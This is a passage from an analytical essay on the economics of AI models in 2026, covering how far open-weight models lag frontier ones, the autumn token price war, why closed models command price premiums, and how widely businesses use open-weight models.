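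But this is the time taken to match the first model of each era, and the leaders release newer models in the meantime. Over the same period, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average, or about three in the time it took to match Opus 4.5. Kimi K2.6, which matched it, came out four days after Claude Opus 4.7. So followers can match each breakthrough faster than the last and still remain several months behind.

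### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months measures how long ago frontier models reached the capability that open-weight models have today. The gap in capability is that lag multiplied by the rate of frontier progress, so if that rate doubles and the lag stays at four months, the gap doubles.

Progress may have sped up in 2026, so that the same lag in months meant a larger gap in capability. ECI scores rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 13 points a year. They then rose at about 27 points a year, reaching 174 with Fable 5.2 in November. A four-month lag equals about four points at the first rate and about nine at the second. Epoch's revisions to the index make this comparison rough, but the cyber scores suggest the same pattern. Mantell and Stewart put the best closed models at 171 in October, 11 points above GLM-5.3, even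 though the lag was only six or seven months.

The gap in points is usually a better test of the convergence forecast than the gap in months. Buyers pay for what a model can do today, and a rival four months behind may be unable to do a job that the leader now does well.

### When is a cheaper model good enough?

A buyer whose task has a fixed difficulty doesn't need a frontier model once a cheap model can do the task. That tends to happen fast. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

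Routine office work may already be past that point. *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) tested two models on 47 tasks using 17 common business programs, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Fable 5 completed all 47 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 completed 45. Composio, which sells software for connecting AI agents to such programs, published the test on its blog. The two-task difference could be luck. If it isn't, it would be worth about $2.55 a task to the company with the invoices, which has $60 at stake on each one, but less than three cents a task to a company with 60 cents at stake.

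People who test frontier models for a living often concede that a more expensive model isn't worth its price for many tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Fable 5.2 no better for most purposes than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5, and recommends it for difficult, complex or very long tasks. Kan and colleagues write that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. A programmer commenting on *how far behind are open models* had both Claude Opus 4.6 and a small open-weight model, but sometimes preferred the weaker one because it forced them to keep understanding the code.

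These judgements and small tests don't establish what share of business use needs a frontier model. Tunguz reported a fall in frontier models' share of tokens, which fits the argument, though a minority of tokens can still account for most of the spending. For some jobs, no model on the market is good enough. On Epoch's own work, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, and the leading closed models failed at anything that needed broader judgement, such as designing an informative experiment.

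As models improve, AI can also do more of the difficult work that buyers need. In about a year, the share of freelance projects that the best agent could complete rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. Nobody could sell AI for most of those projects in 2025, and in late 2026 probably only one or two suppliers could handle some of them. AI becomes cheap for work that only the best models could do a year earlier, but by then the leading companies may be earning their money from newer kinds of work.

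### What could widen or narrow the gap

Closed labs don't always release their best models, so public comparisons may understate their lead. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay between the end of training and release at 218 days for GPT-4 and about 114 days for Claude Mythos. An unreleased model lets a lab respond quickly when a rival catches up, which makes lasting parity less likely, but it doesn't help the lab charge more today.

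Faster research at the leading companies could have a larger effect. The evaluator METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the prediction errors of OpenAI's base models had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in previous years. If competitors can't find the same improvements, the gap in ability will widen even if they stay the same number of months behind.

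The leaders also benefit from having more computing power, but less than one might expect. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored only two points lower. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but it suggests that the second company to reach a given level needs much less computation than the first. More computation also doesn't guarantee a higher score. xAI's Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5, even though Epoch's equally speculative estimate is that it took several times more computation to train.

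Followers can spend less partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Cloutier and colleagues expect distillation to help rivals eventually uncover any lab's advances. But a developer can distil only from a model it can query, so a lab that keeps its best model private slows its imitators but gives up the revenue from selling that model.

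## Have AI prices fallen as they do for a commodity?

AI prices fell fast in 2026, and suppliers of cheaper models matched each other's cuts much as commodity sellers would. The most capable models still cost far more than the rest, and businesses still spent most of their AI budgets on them. How far prices fell depends on which ones you track.

### Four prices that can move apart

AI prices can be measured in four ways. The quality-adjusted price is the lowest price at which buyers can get a fixed level of capability. The list price of the newest top model shows what the best capability on sale costs. The average price paid is buyers' total spending on tokens divided by the number of tokens they buy. The cost per finished task depends on the token price, how many tokens the task takes, and how often the model fails.

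Suppose a company uses a model that costs $10 per million tokens. A job takes 100,000 tokens and half of all attempts succeed, so a finished job costs $2. A year later, a rival sells an equally capable model for $1, and a better model comes out at $15. The better model does the job in 80,000 tokens and succeeds 96% of the time. The company splits its tokens evenly between the two new models.

| Price | First year | Second year | Change |
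|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted price | $10 | $1 | −90% |
| List price of the newest top model | $10 | $15 | +50% |
| Price paid per million tokens | $10 | $8 | −20% |
| Cost per finished job on the top model | $2.00 | $1.25 | −38% |

The company's total bill can also rise while the average price it pays per token falls. If it buys three times as many tokens in the second year at an average price 20% lower, it spends 140% more.

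The average price buyers pay per token can change even when list prices and the choice of model stay the same, because text that a model has recently processed costs less to reuse. At Claude Opus 5's launch prices, a million tokens cost $1.35 if the model reuses 90% of them, processes 8% as new input and generates 2%. They cost $2.25 if it reuses only 70% and processes 28% as new input. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, as saying that long agent sessions reuse a lot of text and so lower the average price.

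Buyers care most about the cost of a finished task, but hardly anyone publishes it. In September 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she would like enterprise customers to pay only for completed work, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026).

### How fast has fixed capability become cheaper?

In the best-known estimate, from March 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each of several older models' scores on six benchmarks. In March 2023, matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024 it cost $0.12. Epoch fitted a steady rate of decline to each series of prices, which gave a 40-fold fall per year for this one and 9-fold to 900-fold for the others.

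The 900-fold figure appears to come from the series for GPT-4o's score on the same science questions, which contains only four models, all released within seven months. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, mostly because of the last model, a small one called Phi 4. Epoch warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. A small model can also match an older one on a public test but do worse at real work, so these rates probably overstate how fast useful capability got cheaper.

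Epoch also measured dollars per token, which misses changes in how many tokens a model needs. That matters more now that reasoning models write thousands of words before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead collected the cost of running entire benchmarks. They found that the price of a given score had fallen very quickly in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. But they point out that much of the recent progress in top scores was possible only with more expensive models.

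Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, proposes a separate rate of price decline for each tier of the market, based on list prices since 2020. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for models under $0.50 per million input tokens, about every 1.6 years for those between $0.50 and $5, and about every 3.6 years for flagship models above $5. The equivalent annual falls of 47%, 36% and 18% are much smaller than Epoch's, partly because Du tracks the price of whatever models are in each tier, even as those models improve.

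Du sorts models into tiers by price, so a flagship that drops below $5 stops counting as a flagship, which makes flagship prices seem to fall more slowly than they do. Time also explains only 3% of the variation in flagship prices, so the 3.6-year figure means very little. I think the study shows only that the price of the best model on sale has not fallen steadily, which makes sense if labs charge a high price for each new leader and discount the old one.

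### The price war of 2026

At the start of the year, companies were encouraging employees to use as much AI as possible, a habit known as "tokenmaxxing". Ramp (2026), which provides corporate cards and bill payment to businesses, reported that its customers' monthly AI spending quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, the average price its customers paid OpenAI and Anthropic peaked in March at $1.15 per million tokens.

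Companies then began to economise. Roytburg reports that Amazon and Meta abandoned their internal leaderboards of token use in May, and that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The research firm Silicon Data's index of token prices, which covers more suppliers than Ramp's, peaked at $2.07 in late May. New top models still pushed the average up. The price paid to Anthropic jumped when Fable 5 came out, and the price paid to OpenAI jumped with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but both increases faded.

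The large cuts came in late summer. Anthropic announced cuts in August, and by early September OpenAI had reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, by 80%. Friar said this made it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. Ramp's average was $0.68, 41% below its March peak. Frontier models' share of tokens had fallen from 53% to 45% in about a month, as some companies made cheaper models the default for all staff, but it was still higher than at the start of July.

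On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which cost its top business customers half as much as the versions they replaced. The same day, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. According to Mills, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model released that month, had become the most used model on OpenRouter. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5, its smallest model, in early October and cut prices by 90% to match Luna.

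Prices kept falling through the autumn. By October 22, Silicon Data's index was below $1, down 54% from its peak, and Ramp's was down 48%. In November, Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist, reported a further fall of 21% in a month in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. If this figure continues Ramp's series, the average had fallen to about $0.50. Google priced its cheapest new model less aggressively. Willison (2026) noted that Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest in its family, came out on November 17 at a price not far from those of the family's much bigger models.

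Ramp's numbers are not fully consistent. Phillips gives the peak as $1.22 in late February instead of $1.15 in March, which may reflect a revision. Ramp's guide to token costs gives an average of $0.72 for April, which is harder to reconcile with a supposed peak only a month earlier. Either prices dropped sharply in the spring and later recovered, or Ramp calculated the two averages differently. Measuring from the peak therefore probably exaggerates the underlying trend, but the fall since August is clear in both Ramp's and Silicon Data's indexes.

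### Why bills rose anyway

The heaviest users' bills rose even as tokens got cheaper. In June, the 1% of companies that spent the most on AI paid about $7,500 per employee per month, up 14% from May, according to The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*. Their spending dipped to about $7,200 in August, when many engineers take holidays, but reached $10,200 in October. The median company's monthly spending per employee rose from $11.38 in June to $16.32 in October. Ramp's figures for the top 1% are volatile because the group is small, and Ramp raised its July estimate by several hundred dollars after late transactions arrived.

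According to TechInformed, Ramp counts subscriptions, coding agents and rented computing power in these bills as well as tokens. Spending on tokens alone was flat in August and September even though businesses used more of them, which Kharazian told Phillips had never happened before. In October, token spending grew by only 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

When the price of tokens falls by 21%, customers have to buy about 27% more of them for revenue to stay the same. Mills cites a report by Citadel Securities, a trading firm, which found that cheaper tokens were increasing use enough to raise total spending. Ramp's data suggest that the extra use was only just making up for the lower prices. The findings may differ because they cover different buyers, since Ramp has data only on its own customers. By Kharazian's estimate, 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic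 earn from businesses, so a few large companies outside Ramp's data could raise total spending even if spending by Ramp's customers stayed flat.

Rising bills are compatible with AI becoming a commodity, because people may buy far more of something once it is cheap. Businesses' purchases are harder to reconcile with the forecast. Although businesses used cheaper models for a large part of their work, the four top lines of models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% the month before.

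### Lower costs, competition or trading down?

The average price paid falls if sellers cut prices or if buyers move to cheaper models, and Ramp's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed. Frontier models accounted for about 45% of tokens and 68% of spending in September. If both figures cover the same purchases, frontier tokens cost about two and a half times as much as other tokens on average. At that ratio, a drop in frontier models' share of tokens from 53% to 45% lowers the average price by only about 7%.

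Roytburg reports much larger falls between August 1 and early September, of 38% for OpenAI and 22% for Anthropic. So this kind of trading down probably explains a small part of the decline. The rest must have come from price cuts, more reuse of text, or switches that don't change the frontier share, such as a company replacing a mid-tier model with Luna.

Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, gives more weight to trading down. He told Phillips that prices fell partly because companies sent work to open-weight models instead of frontier ones. Ramp found little sign of this, since only 3.6% of the businesses in its data used the routing platforms through which it tracks open-weight models. But Ramp's index includes only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would miss much of the switching Hou describes. OpenAI also priced Luna below some open-weight models, which fits Patience's argument that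 open-weight models hold prices down even where few buyers switch.

Competition seems to be the main reason for the sudden cuts. OpenAI may have found cheaper ways to run Luna, but its costs are unlikely to have fallen by 80% within months of launch. Anthropic's 90% cut brought its smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to the same price as OpenAI's, as one would expect if buyers compare the two directly. But Haiku 5.5 was a new model and may also have been cheaper to run than the one it replaced.

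Over several years, lower costs matter more. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes by looking only at open-weight models. Competition between hosts should already have removed most of the profit on these models, so further price drops should reflect lower costs. After accounting for cheaper hardware, they still found substantial gains from better algorithms. Du also credits software, and attributes almost none of the decline to better chips. However, Du's estimate for software is the part of the decline that the measured inputs don't explain, so it could include shrinking profit margins as well as better engineering.

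### Are prices close to cost?

PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest AI prices don't cover the cost of running the models and that lenders are funding the difference. It estimates that the part of Musk's business that includes Grok was losing more than $6 billion a year. If PitchBook is right, these prices would have to rise once the funding ran out, so they are a poor guide to where prices will settle under competition.

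Margins seem to be higher at the top of the market. Dylan Patel estimated in 2025, before the price war, that Anthropic kept more than 60% of its revenue after the cost of running its models. In November 2026, Kharazian still described Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra as the highest-margin models.

Older evidence suggests that top prices can be far above cost. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens read for o1, its first full reasoning model. A few months later DeepSeek charged $0.55 for its own reasoning model, R1. Du concludes that OpenAI's price reflected market power, since nobody could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. R1's price shows that reasoning could be cheap, but o1 may still have been expensive to run. R1 was a different model with a more economical design, and DeepSeek may not have made a profit on it.

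The price war hurt the finances of Anthropic, one of the leaders. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to computing power that Anthropic rented at short notice. New model prices and contract discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026). If Anthropic had sold just as much without the new prices and discounts, it would have roughly broken even.

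That $600 million is about 3.5% of the quarter's $17 billion in revenue, so lower prices hurt Anthropic much less than computing costs did. Anthropic could have made a profit on every token and still lost money overall, because its operating costs include research and the training of future models.

### How much of the market looks like a commodity?

Roytburg compares tokens to salt and wheat. The comparison works fairly well for small models such as Luna and Haiku, whose makers now match each other's prices, but it works badly for the market as a whole. In April 2026, Ramp's customers paid from $0.07 per million tokens for GPT-5-nano to $2.31 for GPT-4o. These prices didn't follow quality closely. GPT-4o was about two years old by then, and Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model, cost $1.00. Some of GPT-4o's customers may have paid more because they reused less text, but others had probably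 just not got round to switching, whereas commodity buyers would normally switch to a cheaper supplier.

The number of serious suppliers has grown. Du calculates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% between early 2023 and early 2026. A standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squared market shares, fell from the equivalent of about two equal-sized firms to about five. That should make it harder for any supplier to hold its price far above cost, although a commodity such as wheat has far more suppliers.

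Buyers also move easily between suppliers. Kharazian told Phillips that billions of dollars can shift from one provider to another within a month when a new model comes out. Many of these buyers are presumably switching because the new model is better or better value, whereas in a true commodity market a new supplier attracts customers only by charging less. So the switching makes it hard for a lab to keep customers, but it doesn't mean the models are interchangeable.

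The commodity part of the market could still grow. Programming and other engineering work made up 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, down since the summer. Customer service's share had risen from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, and Kharazian expects such departments to prefer fast, cheap models. The share of Ramp's customers paying the maker of Grok rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%, and he expects the company to become a third major supplier to businesses. In Shaked and Sutton's theory, a third firm eliminates profits at the top of the market if it can match the quality of the first two.

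## Why do some suppliers charge more for similar capability?

Closed models cost several times as much as open-weight models that do about as well on tests, and many buyers pay the difference. They may be paying partly for reliability, but also for skills the tests miss or to avoid the trouble of switching. A closed model also usually has only one seller, who can charge more.

### How big is the difference?

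*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of these prices. It uses price and usage data from OpenRouter and checks many of its findings against customer records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Two of its four authors work at Microsoft and one at Amazon. By December 2025 the data covered 651 models from 85 developers, and 90 companies that host models. The study measures capability with an index that combines eight benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 24 on this index, and the best model of December 2025 scored more than 70.

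They then ran a regression on 152 models to estimate how price varies with one characteristic when the others stay the same. At the same measured capability, open-weight models were about 87% cheaper, so a closed model cost roughly seven times as much. Different versions of the regression gave discounts of 85% to 91%. In 2026 Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a journal version under the same main title. It used only the OpenRouter data and found a discount of about 90%.

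Two versions of the regression also control for the developer, so in effect they compare a company's open-weight models with its own closed ones. The discount was still at least 85%. The test is rough because only a few companies, such as OpenAI and Google, make both kinds. But the developer's brand and nationality can't explain the discount, because they are the same for both kinds of model.

Competition between hosts better explains why some suppliers charge more for similar capability. Fourteen open-weight models were available from ten or more hosts, while most closed models had one seller. Weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5% of weeks for open-weight models and 0.9% for closed models.

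Competition explains why open-weight models are cheap, but not why so many buyers ignore them. In a chart by Demirer and colleagues, the open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter was about 25% in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December. (Their introduction says the share was always below 30%, which doesn't match the chart.) They attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1. But xAI subsidised that model heavily, and one popular coding app offered it free, so the fall is poor evidence that buyers were returning to closed models for their reliability.

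The paper suggests two reasons why buyers don't use open-weight models more. The index may not capture real differences in capability, or buyers may value these models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer customer support.

Capability that the index doesn't measure probably explains only a small part of closed models' higher prices. In the regression, each extra point on the index went with a price 3% to 5% higher. At that rate, closed models would have to be 38 to 85 points better than their scores to account for the whole price difference. GPT-4 scored only 16 points higher than GPT-3.5. This check is crude, and sellers' prices don't show exactly how much a point is worth to buyers.

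### Do buyers waste $25 billion a year?

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates how much buyers could save by switching from closed models to open-weight ones that are both cheaper and better on benchmarks. On OpenRouter, switching in every such case would have saved $104 million to $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of the platform's revenue. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, so Nagle and Yue scaled up the estimate in three ways, which gave annual savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion for the whole market. They prefer a figure of $24.8 billion, about 70% of all spending.

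This estimate is probably too high. Open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, so some of the open models counted as better were probably worse in practice. The calculation keeps prices fixed, but if most buyers switched, closed labs would cut their prices and hosts would need far more computers. It also doesn't subtract the cost of switching. Nagle, who is affiliated with the Linux Foundation as well as MIT, told MIT Sloan that some companies have good reasons to stay with a closed model because they have built and refined a whole system around it.

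Nagle and Yue treat the $24.8 billion as the value buyers implicitly place on everything except price and benchmark scores, and reliability could account for most of it or almost none.

An 87% discount can also save very little money. Suppose a job takes 100,000 tokens and a closed model costs $2 per million. The job costs 20 cents with the closed model and under 3 cents with an open-weight one at the average discount. If $60 depends on getting the job right, as in the earlier invoice example, the closed model is worth the extra 17 cents if it's right 0.3 percentage points more often. Many buyers might suspect that such a small difference exists, though few could measure it.

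Switching costs could have the same effect. A company that spends $10,000 a year on tokens would save $8,700 by switching, which might be less than it would have to pay a programmer to move and retest its software.

### The same model at different prices

A better test is to compare companies that host the same open-weight model. Demirer and colleagues found that these companies' prices varied widely, with a standard deviation of as much as 1.7 times the average price for some models. Faster hosts charged more, but the other attributes in the study had no statistically significant relationship with price.

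The published analysis doesn't establish whether buyers will pay more for a host with fewer outages. The paper suggests reliability as one possible cause of the price differences, and notes that users may care about uptime, which OpenRouter publishes. But it compares hosts' performance only on speed, the delay before an answer starts, and how much text the model can take in at once. Its estimates of demand use the same three measures and also leave out uptime.

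Hosts may also sell slightly different versions of the same model. For example, some store its parameters with less numerical precision, which saves computing power but can make the answers worse. A low price might therefore reflect poorer task reliability that the study didn't measure.

The demand estimates suggest that many buyers don't look for the cheapest host. For the same model on the same day, a 1% higher price was associated with 1.11% fewer tokens, and a 1% longer delay with 0.13% fewer. If hosts were interchangeable, one that charged even slightly more than its rivals should lose most of its customers.

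I doubt that buyers are this insensitive to price, though. Under the standard pricing formula, a figure of 1.11 implies that a host would maximise its profit by charging about ten times its costs, which is hard to believe in a market with so many hosts. The estimate relies on day-to-day changes, so it probably misses customers who take longer to switch. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so the figure doesn't reflect only buyers' own choices.

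### Why is legal work so cheap?

In the month to December 6, 2025, OpenRouter's users paid an average of $0.16 per million tokens read for legal work, according to Demirer and colleagues. They paid $0.17 for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimisation (helping web pages rank higher in search results). If buyers paid more for reliability wherever mistakes are expensive, we would expect the price for legal work to be high.

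A better model would have cost these users little. Reading a 150,000-word legal file takes about 200,000 tokens, which costs 3 cents at $0.16 per million tokens and $1 at Claude Opus 5's launch price of $5 per million. If the expensive model were one percentage point more likely to get the job right, the extra 97 cents would be worth spending whenever more than $97 was at stake, and most legal work involves far more than that.

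However, the users in this sample probably weren't doing much high-stakes legal work. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that OpenRouter sorts requests by subject with a classifier that reads up to the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts. These prompts come only from users who share their data in return for a discount, which a law firm with confidential files is unlikely to do. The "legal" category is also broad, and 43% of it came under a general heading for government.

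Careful law firms may not have been buying much AI. In the journal version, as quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*, Demirer and colleagues point out that a law firm would first need procedures for checking quality and would have to follow changing rules on professional responsibility.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that AI use in health and finance cost more than the median of $0.73 per million tokens. They suggest these users need accuracy and reliability. That is plausible, but marketing was in the same expensive group, and mistakes in marketing copy are usually easy to fix.

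### Does heavy use of expensive models show demand for reliability?

More generally, Aubakirova and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's average cost and how much people used it. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Claude Sonnet 4 was used about 45% more than Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, although it cost $1.94 per million tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.15. They conclude that demand is not very sensitive to price and that users will pay for "superior reasoning and reliability".

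More expensive models are usually better, so a flat relationship between price and use doesn't show that buyers ignore price. Suppose a basic model costs $0.20 per million tokens and a much better one costs $2, and people use both equally. A line through these two points is flat, but if the better model's price dropped to $0.20, nearly everyone might switch to it. The line is flat because quality and price have opposite effects on use, and we can't work out the size of either effect from it.

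Demirer and colleagues compared different open-weight models without accounting for quality and found that a 1% higher price went with 0.55% less use. Among hosts of the same model, a 1% higher price went with 1.08% less use.

Even if the chart did show that people pay for quality, it couldn't separate reliability from capability, because the study had no data on how often models made mistakes. More than 80% of Claude's tokens went to programming and technology, and Demirer and colleagues describe Anthropic's models as programmers' favourites for much of that year. Those programmers may have wanted the model that could solve the hardest problems.

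One of the study's examples suggests that some buyers pay more out of inertia. According to the study, people reserved the original GPT-4, at $34 per million tokens, for the most demanding tasks. By late 2025, other models could match it at roughly a thousandth of its original price, so anyone still using it was probably running software that nobody had updated. Most buyers had evidently switched to other models, since GPT-4 had less than a thousandth of Claude Sonnet 4's use.

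### Why did Anthropic charge more than OpenAI?

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models, and their best ones are about equally capable. But Roytburg reports that Ramp's customers paid Anthropic an average of 90 cents per million tokens in early September 2026, compared with 48 cents for OpenAI, and that Anthropic had charged nearly double all year. Kharazian said that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power", but that its edge was "wearing down" as OpenAI won a growing share of tokens by charging less.

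The relative price gap widened that summer. The price falls since August 1 imply that OpenAI charged about 77 cents at the start of the month and Anthropic about $1.15. That made Anthropic about 1.5 times as expensive as OpenAI, and by early September it was 1.9 times as expensive. Anthropic's price fell by a smaller percentage, but OpenAI gained share.

These averages also depend on which models customers use. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports figures from Vercel, whose AI Gateway connects software to models from many developers. In the first half of September, OpenAI's two most expensive models on the gateway, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 27% of OpenAI's tokens there and 71% of the spending on its models. OpenAI's cheap models, Luna and Nano, processed more than twice as many tokens as Astra and Sol for a ninth of the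 money.

Without Luna and Nano, OpenAI's average price on Vercel would have been about twice as high. If Ramp's customers used a similar mix, excluding those models would raise OpenAI's average there from 48 cents to about 96, slightly more than Anthropic's 90. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic's average still includes its own small models. Even so, much of the gap probably comes from OpenAI selling so many very cheap tokens, rather than from customers paying Anthropic more for the same thing.

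The companies' top models can be compared more closely. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 two days before GPT-6 Astra, at the same price per token. In the first 12 days, Astra accounted for 7.7% of spending on Vercel and Fable 5.1 for 3.7%, and twice as many teams used Astra. If many buyers had thought Anthropic's model was more dependable and valued that highly, Fable 5.1 should have done better. But it also competed with Anthropic's Opus 5, which cost about half as much per token as the previous Fable and accounted for 22.5% of spending in August.

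Anthropic was good at keeping customers who wanted to spend less. Nine out of ten teams that used Fable 5 on Vercel cut back in August, but more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Anthropic took at least 61% of spending on Vercel every month from December 2025 to August 2026. Demirer and colleagues saw a similar pattern in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained users almost entirely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had little effect on the use of OpenAI's or Google's models. These customers may trust Anthropic, or another Claude model may just be the easiest replacement.

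PitchBook labels the expensive end of a July 2026 price chart "reliability premium". Models there, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the most capable on the market, so the label isn't evidence that reliability explains their higher prices.

### Switching costs, privacy and Chinese origin

Switching costs probably explain part of the price difference, but they don't keep most buyers with one supplier for long. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed ten months earlier. Even the most loyal user groups that Aubakirova and colleagues found, early adopters of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had shrunk by about 60% after five months.

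Companies tend to rely mainly on one model at a time. In Demirer and colleagues' Azure data, about half of companies used a single model in a given month, and most of the others gave one model more than 90% of their work. Companies may therefore replace their main model fairly often without comparing many alternatives, which would favour well-known suppliers.

Privacy is unlikely to explain why closed models in general cost more, because it could favour either open or closed models. A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so no outside supplier sees its data. An engineering manager at Chainguard, a software security company, told ITPro that heavily regulated industries were turning to open-source AI tools because they are more transparent. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic annoyed some Fable users by keeping their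 data for 30 days.

Legal cover is harder to judge because none of these studies measures what buyers pay for it. Nagle told MIT Sloan that worries about reliability, regulation and security are easier to settle with closed models, and a large supplier can put its promises in a contract.

Buyers don't seem to have avoided Chinese models because of their origin, since they used Chinese open-weight models about as much as those from elsewhere. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens over the year to November 2025, and other open-weight models averaged 13.7%. The Chinese share rose from as little as 1.2% to nearly 30% in some weeks.

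However, more than half of OpenRouter's use comes from outside the United States, and American companies may be more wary of Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) reports that the Republican chairs of two House committees wanted to bar Chinese models, which they considered a security risk, from federal contract work. But the companies they named as already using the models included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

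### How widely do businesses use open-weight models?

Aubakirova and colleagues predicted that price would matter more as the quality of models converged. Open-weight models' share of usage did rise a lot in 2026. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that their share of Vercel's tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, and Kitson gives 56% for August. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*, a compilation of OpenRouter's published figures, shows that open-weight models went from 40% of the tokens of the ten largest developers there in March to 60% in mid-June.

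Ramp's August figure of 3.6% of businesses looks tiny by contrast, and even among businesses that paid for any AI it was only 6.4%.

| Date | What the figure counts | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Tokens on OpenRouter (Demirer and colleagues) | 45% |
| December 2025 | Tokens on OpenRouter (Demirer and colleagues) | 25% |
| June 2026 | Tokens on OpenRouter, ten largest developers | 60% |
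| June 2026 | Tokens on Vercel | 29% |
| August 2026 | Tokens on Vercel | 56% |
| August 2026 | Spending on Vercel | 14% |
| August 2026 | All businesses on Ramp | 3.6% |

Ramp's figures disagree with those from Vercel and OpenRouter mainly because Ramp counts companies while the other two count tokens, and a few companies use far more AI than the rest. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that in June the companies it counts as users of open-weight models spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times the median for all businesses that paid for AI. If six companies in every hundred each bought 23 times as many tokens as each of the others, those six would buy about 60% of all tokens.

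Open-weight use is similarly concentrated among Vercel's own customers. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June, when these models handled 29% of tokens.

The samples differ too. Vercel and OpenRouter serve software developers and make it easy to try a new model. Ramp covers more than 70,000 American companies of many kinds. However, Сизов notes that these companies lean towards technology and that large enterprises often use other payment providers. Companies the size of Airbnb or DoorDash may therefore be missing.

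Ramp's figures are also imprecise. The routing platforms it tracks sell closed models too, so Ramp thinks true use is lower. But its method would miss a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, or that buys a product such as Cursor with a Chinese model inside. The true figure could be higher or lower than 3.6%.

Spending has shifted to open-weight models much less than token use has. On Vercel in August, closed models accounted for 44% of tokens but 86% of spending, so a closed token cost about eight times as much as an open-weight one on average. Of the companies that Ramp counts as open-weight users, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Many companies evidently use cheap models for some work and expensive ones for the rest. They may choose the expensive models for work where a mistake would have serious consequences, which would fit the forecast, or just for work that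 cheaper models can't do.

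## Can buyers tell which AI is more reliable?

Buyers will pay more for a reliable model only if they can tell it from an unreliable one. A company can look up a model's price and capability test scores in a few minutes, but it usually learns how often the model fails at the company's own tasks only after it has started paying. A supplier may therefore be unable to charge more for reliability even when buyers value it highly.

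### What happens when buyers can't see quality

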